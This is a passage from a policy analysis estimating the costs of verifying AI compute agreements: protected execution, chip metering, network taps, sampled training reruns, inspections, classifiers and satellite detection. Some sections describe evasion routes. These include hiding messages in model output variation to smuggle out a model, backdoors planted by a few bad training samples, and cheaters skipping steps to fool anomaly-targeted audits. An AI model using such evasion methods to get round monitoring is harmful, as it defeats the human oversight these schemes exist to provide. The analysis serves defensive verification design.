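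For this fleet, each percentage point of overhead costs as much as adding $250 of hardware to every chip. Software that slows the chips by 2% therefore costs the equivalent of $500 per chip even if the software itself is free, which is more than a $400 device that causes no slowdown.

The result is proportional to the chip price. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses $30,000 for an H100, which raises the fleet's annual cost to $6 billion and the cost of 1% overhead to $60 million. That is a 2023 price for an older chip, so an analyst should replace it with what the fleet's owners pay today. Including interest raises the estimate by about as much. At a 7% discount rate, the fleet costs $6.1 billion a year even at $25,000 per chip.

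Chip prices also exclude the cost of the buildings, networks and power supplies that a slowed chip ties up. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a 100-megawatt data centre that lost 1% of its output would lose nearly $24 million a year in revenue. But slowing a chip loses no output if the chip can finish the work overnight, when it would otherwise have sat idle. If an operator already uses protected execution to reassure its customers, that overhead belongs in the baseline.

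Engineers often report how much longer a job takes, which differs from the share of output lost. If a job takes 25% longer, the chip produces 20% less in the same time, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. The difference between the two percentages grows with the slowdown, so if a job takes five times as long (400% longer), the chip produces 80% less.

### Protected execution

Nvidia sells protected execution under the name Confidential Computing. The chip starts in a locked state, the system encrypts data whenever it leaves the chip, and the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded. Cloud customers use this feature to keep their data secret from the cloud company. A regulator could use the signed records as evidence of what ran.

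The best measurements on a recent chip come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with protection on and off, using one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

| Job | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Answering users, one chip, patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering users, four chips | 1.5% |
| Answering users, eight chips | About 3% |
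| Answering users, one chip, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
| Training, eight chips, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 12% |
| Training, eight chips, 8-bit numbers | 19% |

The losses have two causes. The first is an extra delay of about 12 microseconds each time the server's main processor sends a piece of work to the chip, which adds up when software sends nearly 200 pieces for each word or part of a word. Bundling the pieces into one package removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The second cause is the encryption of traffic between chips, which takes 10% to 18% of the bandwidth, and software can't avoid it. Training loses more because its chips constantly exchange data.

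If half of the illustrative fleet serves users at 3% overhead and half trains models at 12%, protected execution costs $75 million plus $300 million, or $375 million a year. But with unpatched software, overhead on the half that serves users would be 35%, which alone would cost $875 million a year. Asad and Grunseid found that the popular software packages didn't yet include the patch by default. A government that required protected execution too early could therefore impose a cost that a few months of software work would have removed.

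The low figures also depend on the job. With eight chips, the loss was about 14% when answers were short and 1% when they were eight times as long. Slowed chips draw less power because they spend more time waiting, but they can use more energy per unit of output, about 29% more in one of the unpatched tests.

Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may want the technology's overhead to look small. Nvidia, which reports similar results for answering users, may want the same because it sells the chips. Asad and Grunseid's method is sound, though, and they publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of Nvidia's previous generation of chips that also found transfers between the main processor and the chip to be an important source of delay.

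A bigger problem is that Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers. Protected execution blocks the fast path that network cards normally use to reach a chip's memory, so data has to go through the main processors instead. The overhead for a large training run is probably higher than 12%, but nobody seems to have measured it. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time it takes to start a protected system and check its signatures.

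A verification scheme might not need all of this encryption. Baker and colleagues sketch a system in which chips sign certificates for their work. It relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from running software without an approved signature, and treats Confidential Computing as optional. A scheme without the encryption could avoid much of the overhead, but it would need another way to keep the developer's secrets from the verifier.

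### Metering on the chip

The most detailed metering design that Ansari reviews comes from James Petrie, the former Intel firmware engineer. It would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and only a signed licence can top it up. When the allowance runs out, the block stops circuitry that the chip needs.

Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks use fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This share may not predict the added cost, but if the price rose in proportion, metering would add about 0.5%, or $125 per chip. For a million chips, that is $125 million, or $25 million a year over five years.

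Chip area is a poor guide to the cost, however. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for defences against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or cause errors with voltage spikes. Even if those defences doubled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1% of the chip. The larger costs are engineers' time and delay.

CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading chip at $500 million. If the blocks added 10% (an invented share), they would cost $50 million for each new generation. Much of that would go to testing, because a faulty block could shut down a working chip. An error that stopped the whole illustrative fleet for one day would waste $13.7 million of compute.

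Delaying a chip's launch could cost even more. Suppose a new generation delivers 30% more output for the same money, and testing the blocks delays its launch by a month. Buyers of a million chips would use older ones for that month and lose 30% of a month's output, or $125 million. A three-month delay would cost $375 million, even though the blocks would still take up 0.5% of the chip.

Mistakes in hardware are also hard to fix. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and related security technology. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others last as long as the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the illustrative fleet were halfway through its life, scrapping it would destroy $12.5 billion of value, so a 1% chance each year of having to do so is an expected loss of $125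 million a year.

A cheaper design would use the counters that already track operations on the H100, so it would need no new circuits. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and owners can reach them through the firmware, so a dishonest owner might be able to alter them. A stronger design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it would inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. A 2% slowdown would cost $100 million a year, so that estimate could easily be the most important number for this design.

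### Network taps and a trusted cluster

Taps don't require changing the chip, but their cost depends heavily on where they go. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips very difficult, because those links carry terabytes a second, use proprietary technology and sometimes sit in the same package as the chip. Adding taps there would mean redesigning the links. Connections between servers are slower and more standardised, so they are easier to tap, but taps there miss everything that happens inside a server.

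If a tap costs $500 (an invented price), one for each of a million chips would cost $500 million, or $100 million a year over five years. One for every eight-chip server would cost $12.5 million a year. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. At these speeds a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less, so it would have to record samples or analyse the data on the spot.

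The samples then go to a trusted cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". If the cluster needs 10,000 chips, 1% of the fleet, it costs another $50 million a year, excluding the building and its guards. The verifier has to supply and protect the machines, and the developer has to make sure that no secrets leave the building. The room might also need shielding against radio signals.

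The development cost is harder to estimate than the hardware cost. Someone has to write software that can confirm from samples of traffic that the cluster ran only the declared program, and Baker and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. Multiplying the number of engineers by their pay works for a known task, but it can't give a reliable figure for research that might fail.

A much cheaper version monitors only the data centre's links to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would strip hidden signals from the traffic and compute a fingerprint of everything that passes. The verifier would keep the fingerprints, while the developer would keep the data and have to produce it on request.

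They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months, and its parts to cost less than the labour. Five engineers working for six months at $240,000 a year each would cost $600,000, so the total with parts would be under $1.2 million. A finished system for real data centres would cost more, and nobody has built even the demonstration device yet.

The gateway is cheap because it checks less. It makes the results of undeclared work hard to get out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. Some data could still get out, because AI models give slightly different outputs on different runs and a developer could hide messages in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

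Taps and protected execution also conflict. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, but protected execution encrypts that traffic. A government that wanted both would have to pay for a way to manage the keys as well.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

To check training by rerunning parts of it, a verifier needs saved copies of the model from different points in the run. The developer seals its records, the verifier picks some steps at random, and a separate computer repeats them to check whether the results match.

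The duplicate compute can be cheap because the verifier needs to check only a sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give a verifier who makes 3,200 checks a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a similar figure for checking a company's answers to users: about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting cheating, if the company cheats on a tenth of its answers and the test recognises only 1% of the false ones.

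If each of the 3,200 checks repeats one minute of work by 1,000 chips, the checks take about 53,000 chip-hours in total. A chip worth $5,000 a year costs 57 cents an hour, so the checks cost about $30,000.

Making the work repeatable costs far more. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Chips normally use whichever order is fastest. To get identical results, the developer has to force a fixed order, which slows training. The developer has to do this at every step because nobody knows in advance which steps the verifier will pick.

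In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found that repeatable training took 13% to 50% longer on models with seven billion parameters, depending on the length of the texts, so the chips lost 12% to 33% of their output. Keeping the records added less than 1%. If half of the illustrative fleet trains models, a 12% loss costs $300 million a year, ten thousand times the $30,000 cost of reruns.

These were small fine-tuning runs, and the verifier needed the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Producing results that match on any hardware costs much more. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 48 H100s so that anyone could repeat any step exactly, even on a home computer. They put the cost at about five times that of ordinary optimised training.

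Even that is an underestimate for their actual run, because the comparison leaves out the fingerprint of the model that their system computed at every step. With fingerprints, the system processed 169,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 1.136 million for ordinary training, which is 6.7 times slower. Better engineering could narrow the gap, since their software computed the fingerprints on the main processor and they plan to move that work to the AI chip.

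The cost of repeatability may fall a lot. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which supposedly gives identical results on a leading model with very little slowdown. A verifier could also accept results that are merely close, which would avoid the slowdown but leave a dishonest developer some room to hide things.

Sampling detects large violations much better than small ones. Donaghy and colleagues consider a training run of roughly 85,000 steps, and they warn that a few pieces of bad data can give a model a hidden backdoor. If the bad data appeared in only one step, a verifier would have to rerun 95% of the steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. A hundred random checks would almost certainly catch a developer that invented a tenth of its training records.

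Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by concentrating on steps with unusual records. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheater had changed a training setting. When the cheater skipped steps, the records looked normal, and an audit with the same chance of picking a bad step took 38% longer than one that sampled evenly. Since the cheater chooses how to cheat, a cautious budget should be based on even sampling.

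Cryptographic proofs could replace reruns in principle. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check the proof without repeating the work or seeing the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

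Producing the proof is still much slower than running the model. If the 131-second proof covers 512 tokens, an H100 could do the underlying calculation in about 0.03 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 4,000 times as long. The proof also leaves out the parts of training that calculate and apply changes to the model's weights, so it can show how a finished model scores on a test, but not how the developer trained it.

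### Retrofitting old chips or waiting for new ones

Ansari grades each mechanism on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Metering, proofs of training and protected execution strong enough for regulators all get "requires R&D", the second-lowest grade. The grade for protected execution may be slightly out of date, because Ansari's review describes it as limited to one chip at a time, and Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight chips two months later.

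Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that building mechanisms into chips would take 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari fears that advanced chipmaking could spread to more countries by then, perhaps as early as 2032, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanism.

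How quickly new chips' share of the fleet rises depends on how fast the fleet grows. The table assumes that every chip lasts five years and that all new chips have the mechanism.

| Years after the first new chips | Share of compute covered, steady purchases | Share covered, purchases double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% |

If the fleet grows rapidly, most of it could have the mechanism within two years, so an estimate of four years for deployment may be too pessimistic. Spending heavily on old chips would then make little sense, because they would soon be a small part of the fleet.

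Retrofitting is quicker and sometimes cheap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers, because the chips already have the security features. Taps between servers can also be added to existing equipment. But the cost of a device fitted to an old chip is spread over fewer years. A $500 tap costs $100 a year on a new chip with a five-year life and $200 a year on one with two and a half years left, unless the owner can move the tap to the next chip.

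Replacing old chips early is by far the most expensive option. If the chips in the illustrative fleet were halfway through their lives, replacing them would destroy $12.5 billion of value, while putting a tap on every chip would cost $500 million. Owners would keep some of that value if they could move the old chips to work that the rules don't cover.

Waiting for new chips adds no hardware cost, but it leaves the old chips unchecked, and a small share of a large fleet can still do a lot of computing. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in a month. A government that waits would still need to know where groups of that size are and who is using them.

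## Estimating the cost of inspections and remote detection

The simplest way to find out where chips are is to send inspectors to count them. This needs no new technology and works on old chips as well as new ones. Checking a chip takes minutes, but getting to the building can take days, so the cost depends mostly on how many buildings the inspectors must visit.

### The sampling rule

Inspectors only need to check a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared *N* chips, with a serial number and an address for each, and *M* of them have been secretly removed. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the operators to produce those chips.

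- One check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *M*/*N*.
- A series of *n* checks all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − *M*/*N*)^*n*.
- To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need enough checks to bring that figure down to 1 − *p*.

Taking logarithms gives the number of checks:

*checks per year = rounds per year × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)*

This version of the rule comes from Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation in a fleet of one million chips, inspectors need about 230 checks per round if 10,000 chips are missing and about 2,300 if 1,000 are missing. If the fleet grows tenfold and the number of missing chips stays the same, they need about ten times as many checks.

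The number of inspection rounds needed each year depends on how quickly a developer could commit the violation. A developer who needs 10,000 chips for a year could instead use 40,000 chips for three months, so inspectors would have to come every quarter. But 4% of the chips would then be missing, so 57 checks per round would be enough. Four rounds make 228 checks a year, almost the same as before, so the developer gains nothing by using more chips for less time.

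The rule assumes that a check always detects a missing chip. If half the missing chips had been replaced by convincing fakes, the inspectors would need 460 checks instead of 230. Sampling also can't find chips that never appeared on the list. Baker would look for those by monitoring chip factories, their suppliers and the companies that sell data-centre equipment, which would add to the cost.

### Why the number of sites matters more

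If the million chips are spread evenly over 500 sites, 230 randomly chosen chips will be at about 184 different sites, so a budget for 230 checks has to cover more than a few days' work.

Inspectors could travel less by visiting fewer sites and checking more chips at each, but this works only if the missing chips came from many sites. The table shows the inspections needed for a 90% chance of detecting the loss when 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 1 million, held at 500 sites with 2,000 chips each.

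| Where the missing chips came from | Sites to visit | Checks per site | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from each of 500 sites | 1 | 217 | 217 |
| 200 from each of 50 sites | 22 | 44 | 968 |
| All 2,000 from each of 5 sites | 184 | 1 | 184 |

In the last case, with five empty sites, the rule gives 230 visits. The rule allows inspectors to pick the same site twice, which they wouldn't do in practice. Without repeats, they need 184 visits. Avoiding repeats makes a negligible difference for a million chips, but for 500 sites it reduces the number of visits by a fifth.

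The inspectors don't know how the missing chips are distributed, and a smuggler who understands the rule will empty whole sites. A cautious budget therefore has to cover all 184 visits.

For an illustrative visit, two inspectors each spend a 40-hour week, including travel, at $115 an hour ($9,200). Flights and hotels cost $5,000, and two of the operator's staff spend two days escorting the inspectors at $120 an hour ($3,840). The total is $18,040 per visit, or $3.3 million for 184 visits. If each check takes ten minutes, the inspectors' time on the checks themselves costs about $3,500 across all the visits.

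The order of the visits also matters, because an operator could truck chips from a site that inspectors have already seen to one they haven't. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep any chips they receive for a minimum period, so that a site can't always claim that the chips inspectors ask to see have just left. This costs the inspectors little, but owners lose some freedom to move chips to where they need them.

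### Baker's comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Baker asked whether inspecting AI chips would cost much more than these inspections, which countries already accept, and compared the two in three ways.

The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and many of these presumably had no advanced AI chips. That many inspections would allow about three to 29 visits to each data centre a year.

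**Items examined.** IAEA inspectors verified 25,000 seals a year. Baker added 140,000 items from stocktaking, assuming that inspectors examined 250 items at each of 80% of 700 facilities, which brought the nuclear total to 165,000. For AI, Baker assumed that the world had 2.5 billion suitable chips and that a serious violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, at most 3.5 times the nuclear total. Baker compared both figures with the size of the world economy, because a world that could afford 2.5 billion AI chips could also afford more inspections.

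**Interruptions.** Baker assumed that inspections stopped the average nuclear facility for two days a year. Nuclear energy sales made up 0.4% of world product, so the loss was 0.4% × 2/365, or 0.002% of world product. Finding 10,000 missing AI chips requires checking 0.023% of all AI chips, however many there are. Baker assumed that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips produced everything in the world economy. The loss would then be 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006% of world product.

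If world product is about $100 trillion a year, those percentages come to $2 billion for nuclear inspections and $6 billion for AI chips. Baker counted any cost below ten times the nuclear cost as roughly similar to it, and warned that the approximations were extremely rough.

Several of the assumptions look different in 2026.

| Baker's assumption | Compared with recent figures |
|---|---|
| There are 100 to 1,000 large data centres, twice as many as five years earlier | At the same pace there would now be 150 to 1,500. Two visits a year to 1,500 sites would be 3,000 inspections |
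| A violation takes at least 10,000 chips for a year | Reasonable for California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 8,000 H100s a year. The European threshold of 10²⁵ takes about 800 |
| The world has between 600,000 and 600 billion AI chips | The low end is out of date. By one estimate, smugglers alone took over 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025 |
| Each check stops 100 chips for a day | Nobody has measured this. Stopping a large training run could idle 10,000 chips or more |
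| AI chips produce all of world output | Far too high, as Baker intended |
| Inspections stop a nuclear facility for two days a year | A guess, and possibly too high, because reactors also stop for refuelling and inspectors can come then |

The number of data centres is the weakest part of this test. The old count included sites without AI chips, and the recent building boom has probably added AI sites faster than the old trend. The size of data centres has also changed. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre holds around 70,000 chips. A violation using 10,000 chips could be hidden in a seventh of its racks, so inspectors would need to check more than one chip there.

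The estimated cost falls sharply if we drop the assumption that AI chips produce all of world output. If the world has 20 million AI chips and each produces $5,000 of computing a year (both figures are illustrative), their annual output is worth $100 billion. Losing 0.006% of that costs about $6 million instead of $6 billion.

The other corrections raise the cost again. Catching violations involving 800 chips takes 12.5 times as many checks, which raises the cost of interruptions to about $79 million. If each of those checks also stopped a 10,000-chip training run for a day, the cost would be $7.9 billion. Inspectors could avoid most of this cost by waiting for a break between runs, or by reading serial numbers without switching anything off. Anyone planning an inspection scheme should therefore start with a trial at a working data centre to measure how many chips have to stop and for how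 long.

### What existing inspectors cost

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. The largest parts of the verification budget are:

- €68.6 million for the three divisions that apply safeguards in different groups of countries
- €25 million for instruments
- €18.2 million for information technology
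- €18 million for overall management and shared services
- €14.4 million for information analysis
- €12.6 million for analytical services

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,300 locations. Dividing the whole verification budget by 3,000 gives about €57,000 per activity, while dividing only the cost of the three country divisions gives about €23,000. At those rates, 184 visits would cost between €4.2 million and €10.5 million.

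Dividing the budget by days in the field instead gives a cost per day. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites and other locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At the 2026 budget, that is about €12,000 a day, or €4,900 for the three country divisions alone. The cost per day is more useful for a large data centre, where a thorough count could take a week.

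These averages are only a guide, because they include the cost of a laboratory that analyses nuclear material, which counting chips doesn't require. They also leave out the work that the IAEA funds through voluntary contributions, and the time of the staff who host inspectors or keep each country's nuclear accounts.

Only 183 of the IAEA's 3,011 field verifications in 2018 were "complementary accesses", which require at most 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Chip inspectors would need to make short-notice visits more often, since an operator could remove chips overnight. The inspectorate would have to station inspectors near the sites or keep them on call, and either would make each visit more expensive than the IAEA's average cost per visit suggests.

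The United States already has a closer equivalent. Officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, based at embassies and consulates, visit foreign buyers to check whether American goods are where they should be. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 of these "end-use checks" in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. A year earlier, its officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to Congress.wiki.

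The bureau doesn't appear to publish a cost per check, but its budget allows a rough estimate. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Dividing that by 1,840 checks gives about $47,000 per check. This is an upper limit because the same money also paid for criminal investigations.

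Dividing the cost of an officer by the number of checks each one makes gives a lower estimate. The officers made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that there are 25 officers, so each makes about 65 checks per year. The bureau has asked Congress for $151.9 million to hire 290 special agents and about 40 more officers abroad, an average of $460,000 per post. At that price, each check costs about $7,100. The true cost is probably higher, because postings abroad tend to cost more than jobs at home and the officers also need analysts to choose their targets.

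The illustrative cost of $18,040 per visit falls between these two figures. At $7,100 to $47,000 each, 184 visits would cost $1.3 million to $8.7 million. They would also add a tenth to the bureau's current workload, and most data centres would take longer to check than a single shipment. The bureau could expand if Congress agrees. It has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. At the present rate per officer, 40 more officers could make about 2,600 more checks a year.

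### Checks that nobody follows up

An inspection is worth little if nobody acts on the result. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that the bureau had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. Of these, 99 were still open in the bureau's records. Nobody had carried out 23 of the open checks, and the other 76 had missed the deadlines for closing a case, half of them by more than a year.

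In 13 cases, staff hadn't put buyers with unsatisfactory results on the bureau's watch list. The bureau's computer system can't send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to go through the records one by one. Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. An inspection budget therefore has to include the people who read the results, and the detection probability should be lower if some planned visits never happen.

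Figures from the same audit illustrate the sampling rule. In fiscal 2023, its busiest year in the audit, the bureau selected 238 checks from about 1.9 million exports to China and Hong Kong. If 1% of those exports had been diverted and the bureau had chosen its checks at random, it would have had about a 91% chance of finding at least one diverted export. With the previous year's 62 checks, the chance would have been 46%. The bureau's analysts look for high-risk shipments, so its actual chances were higher if they chose well.

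But 1% of 1.9 million exports is 19,000, and finding one of them does not recover the rest. The sampling rule suits a treaty, where a single missing chip can expose a violation. A government that wants to recover smuggled chips needs to find most of them, so the cost per chip found is a better guide.

Choosing targets well can make the cost of finding each problem quite low. The State Department checks military exports under a separate programme, and fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. If chip inspections had the same rate of unfavourable results and cost $7,100 each, each unfavourable result would cost at least $21,000 on average. Some of those results would be paperwork problems rather than smuggling.

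### Cloud records

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents, but not necessarily what the customer runs on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers cannot easily falsify billing records, and that companies also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their machines running.

Billing records are enough to rule out most customers as having performed 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 would need 69 million hours to perform that many, which is about 290 days for a customer with 10,000 chips and nearly 80 years for one with 100. Companies need these records to send bills, so keeping them is part of the baseline and only the work of searching them counts as an added cost. If 25 cloud companies each had an engineer who costs $240,000 a year spend three months on the search software, the total would be $1.5 million,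 equivalent to $366,000 a year over five years at a 7% discount rate.

Ansari points out the main gap, which is that one company's records don't cover its rivals' customers or chips that developers own themselves. A developer could split a training run among three cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. Closing that gap would take a shared register of large customers, and the register would be a valuable target for hackers and competitors.

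### Workload classifiers

A customer with enough chips to train a large model might be using them for something else. A workload classifier is software meant to distinguish training from other uses by how the chips behave. Heim, Fist and their co-authors expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular data traffic between them and little internet traffic.

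The best-known result is 95% accuracy, from classifiers trained on a public Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset with over 3,000 jobs and ten types of model. Heim and colleagues say the result might not carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They add that such studies tend to cover few hardware set-ups.

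The jobs also came from people who weren't trying to fool the classifier. Ansari found no systematic tests of classifiers on training disguised as something else, and notes that accuracy falls when a developer splits training between providers. A disguise would probably slow training, so classifiers might still deter some developers by making evasion expensive.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when reportable jobs are rare. Suppose customers run 10,000 jobs a year and 100 of them are reportable. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about the other 9,900 jobs and therefore 99% accurate. A regulator needs to know both the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of reportable jobs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other jobs it leaves unflagged.

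### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 95% of reportable jobs and 95% of other jobs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are reportable, it flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900. About 84% of the 590 flags are therefore false.

If each flag takes an investigator 25 hours at $115 an hour, the investigations cost $1.7 million a year, of which $1.4 million is spent on false alarms. The total is about $18,000 for each reportable job found. If each falsely flagged customer also pays a lawyer for ten hours at $157 an hour, together they spend another $777,000.

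False flags cost far more if the cloud company pauses each flagged job until somebody has cleared it. For a job on 1,000 chips, a three-day pause wastes about $41,000 of compute at 57 cents per chip-hour. Pausing all 495 falsely flagged jobs would cost $20 million. A regulator could avoid this cost by letting jobs continue during an investigation, but some real violations might finish before anyone stopped them.

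A more specific classifier would save a lot of work, even if it caught no more violations.

| Specificity | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Cost of investigating all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 84% | $1.7 million |
| 99% | 99 | 51% | $558,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% | $302,000 |

Checking billing records first may be easier than building a better classifier. Suppose the records show that only 500 of the 10,000 jobs used enough compute to be reportable, and that these include all 100 reportable jobs. Run on those 500, the same 95% classifier would produce 95 true flags and 20 false ones. Investigating them would cost $331,000, less than with 99% specificity and no billing records.

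Running the classifier on the same job every day would help less than it seems. As with false readings in location checks, an unusual job is likely to look unusual every time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a physical limit on data transfer between groups of chips, which would need less guesswork. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users in text send out very little. An operator could give each group of, say, 128 chips a fast internal network and a very slow link to everything else, so the group could serve users but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had added a faster cable. The main cost would fall on owners who wanted to switch those chips to training later.

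### Power meters and satellites

Operators already measure electricity use, which gives a rough idea of how much computing a building could be doing. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the capacity of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is too small to pick out from the building's electricity bill. A run on 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts and be much easier to detect.

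Power readings can be hard to interpret because climate models and financial simulations, like AI training, can keep many chips busy for weeks. In studies of scientific computing, some classifiers that use only power data have reached accuracies similar to the 95% result, but Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that power readings alone would be a weak test against a government that wants to cheat. It suggests they could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then match known jobs to their power readings.

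An analyst can't estimate the cost of power monitoring without knowing its false-alarm rate. The meters add almost no cost, but investigating alarms could cost from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to many millions. A government could measure the rate fairly cheaply by paying a few data centres to label their own jobs for several months and testing a classifier against those labels.

Analysts can use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. Computers give off heat, which shows up in infrared images, and Baker mentions that analysts can also look for roofs where snow doesn't settle. Many other buildings are also warm, though. Suppose that a country has 20,000 large, hot buildings, ten of which are secret data centres, and that the analysts have 95% sensitivity and specificity (all invented figures). They would flag nine or ten of the secret data centres and about 1,000 other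 buildings. Visiting them all at $18,040 each would cost $18 million, or $1.9 million for each secret data centre found, even if the images were free.

The government would also need the right to enter those buildings. A developer could make the search harder by spreading chips over many smaller sites and training across them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for hidden buildings.

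Nuclear inspectors have rarely found secret sites on their own. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after the Gulf War, where the inspectors had exceptional powers. The IAEA's budget leaves out what those agencies spent, so its €14.4 million for information analysis understates the cost of finding hidden sites. An estimate for AI should include only the intelligence spending that compute governance adds, but governments are unlikely to publish that figure.

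Remote detection can still pay for itself by helping inspectors choose which sites to visit. Suppose that power and cloud records narrow the 500 sites in the earlier example to 100 suspicious ones, and that all five empty sites are among them. Inspectors would then need 37 visits instead of 184 to have a 90% chance of finding an empty site, which would save about $2.7 million. If a smuggler had made the empty sites' records look normal, and all five were among the other 400 sites, those 37 visits would find nothing. Even in that case, adding 50 random visits to the other sites would give inspectors a 49% chance of finding an empty one. The 87 visits would cost $1.6 million.

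## Comparing the cost of alternative measures

To compare the cost of certifications, location checks and inspections, an analyst has to choose one result and estimate what each measure would cost to achieve it. Their prices alone don't show which is the best value, because each measure has a different chance of catching a different violation.

### What has to be equal

Two costs are comparable only if six things match. The table gives the settings for an illustrative comparison covering one million exported chips at 500 foreign sites, with 2,000 chips each.

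| What must match | Setting |
|---|---|
| Violation | 10,000 chips gone, taken by emptying five whole sites |
| Detection probability | 90% |
| Chips covered | All one million, old and new |
| Opponent | A smuggling ring that can bribe a site's operator but can't copy a key out of a chip |
| Time horizon | Detection within a year, with one-off costs spread over five years |
| Baseline | Sites know their chips' serial numbers but run no tracking software |

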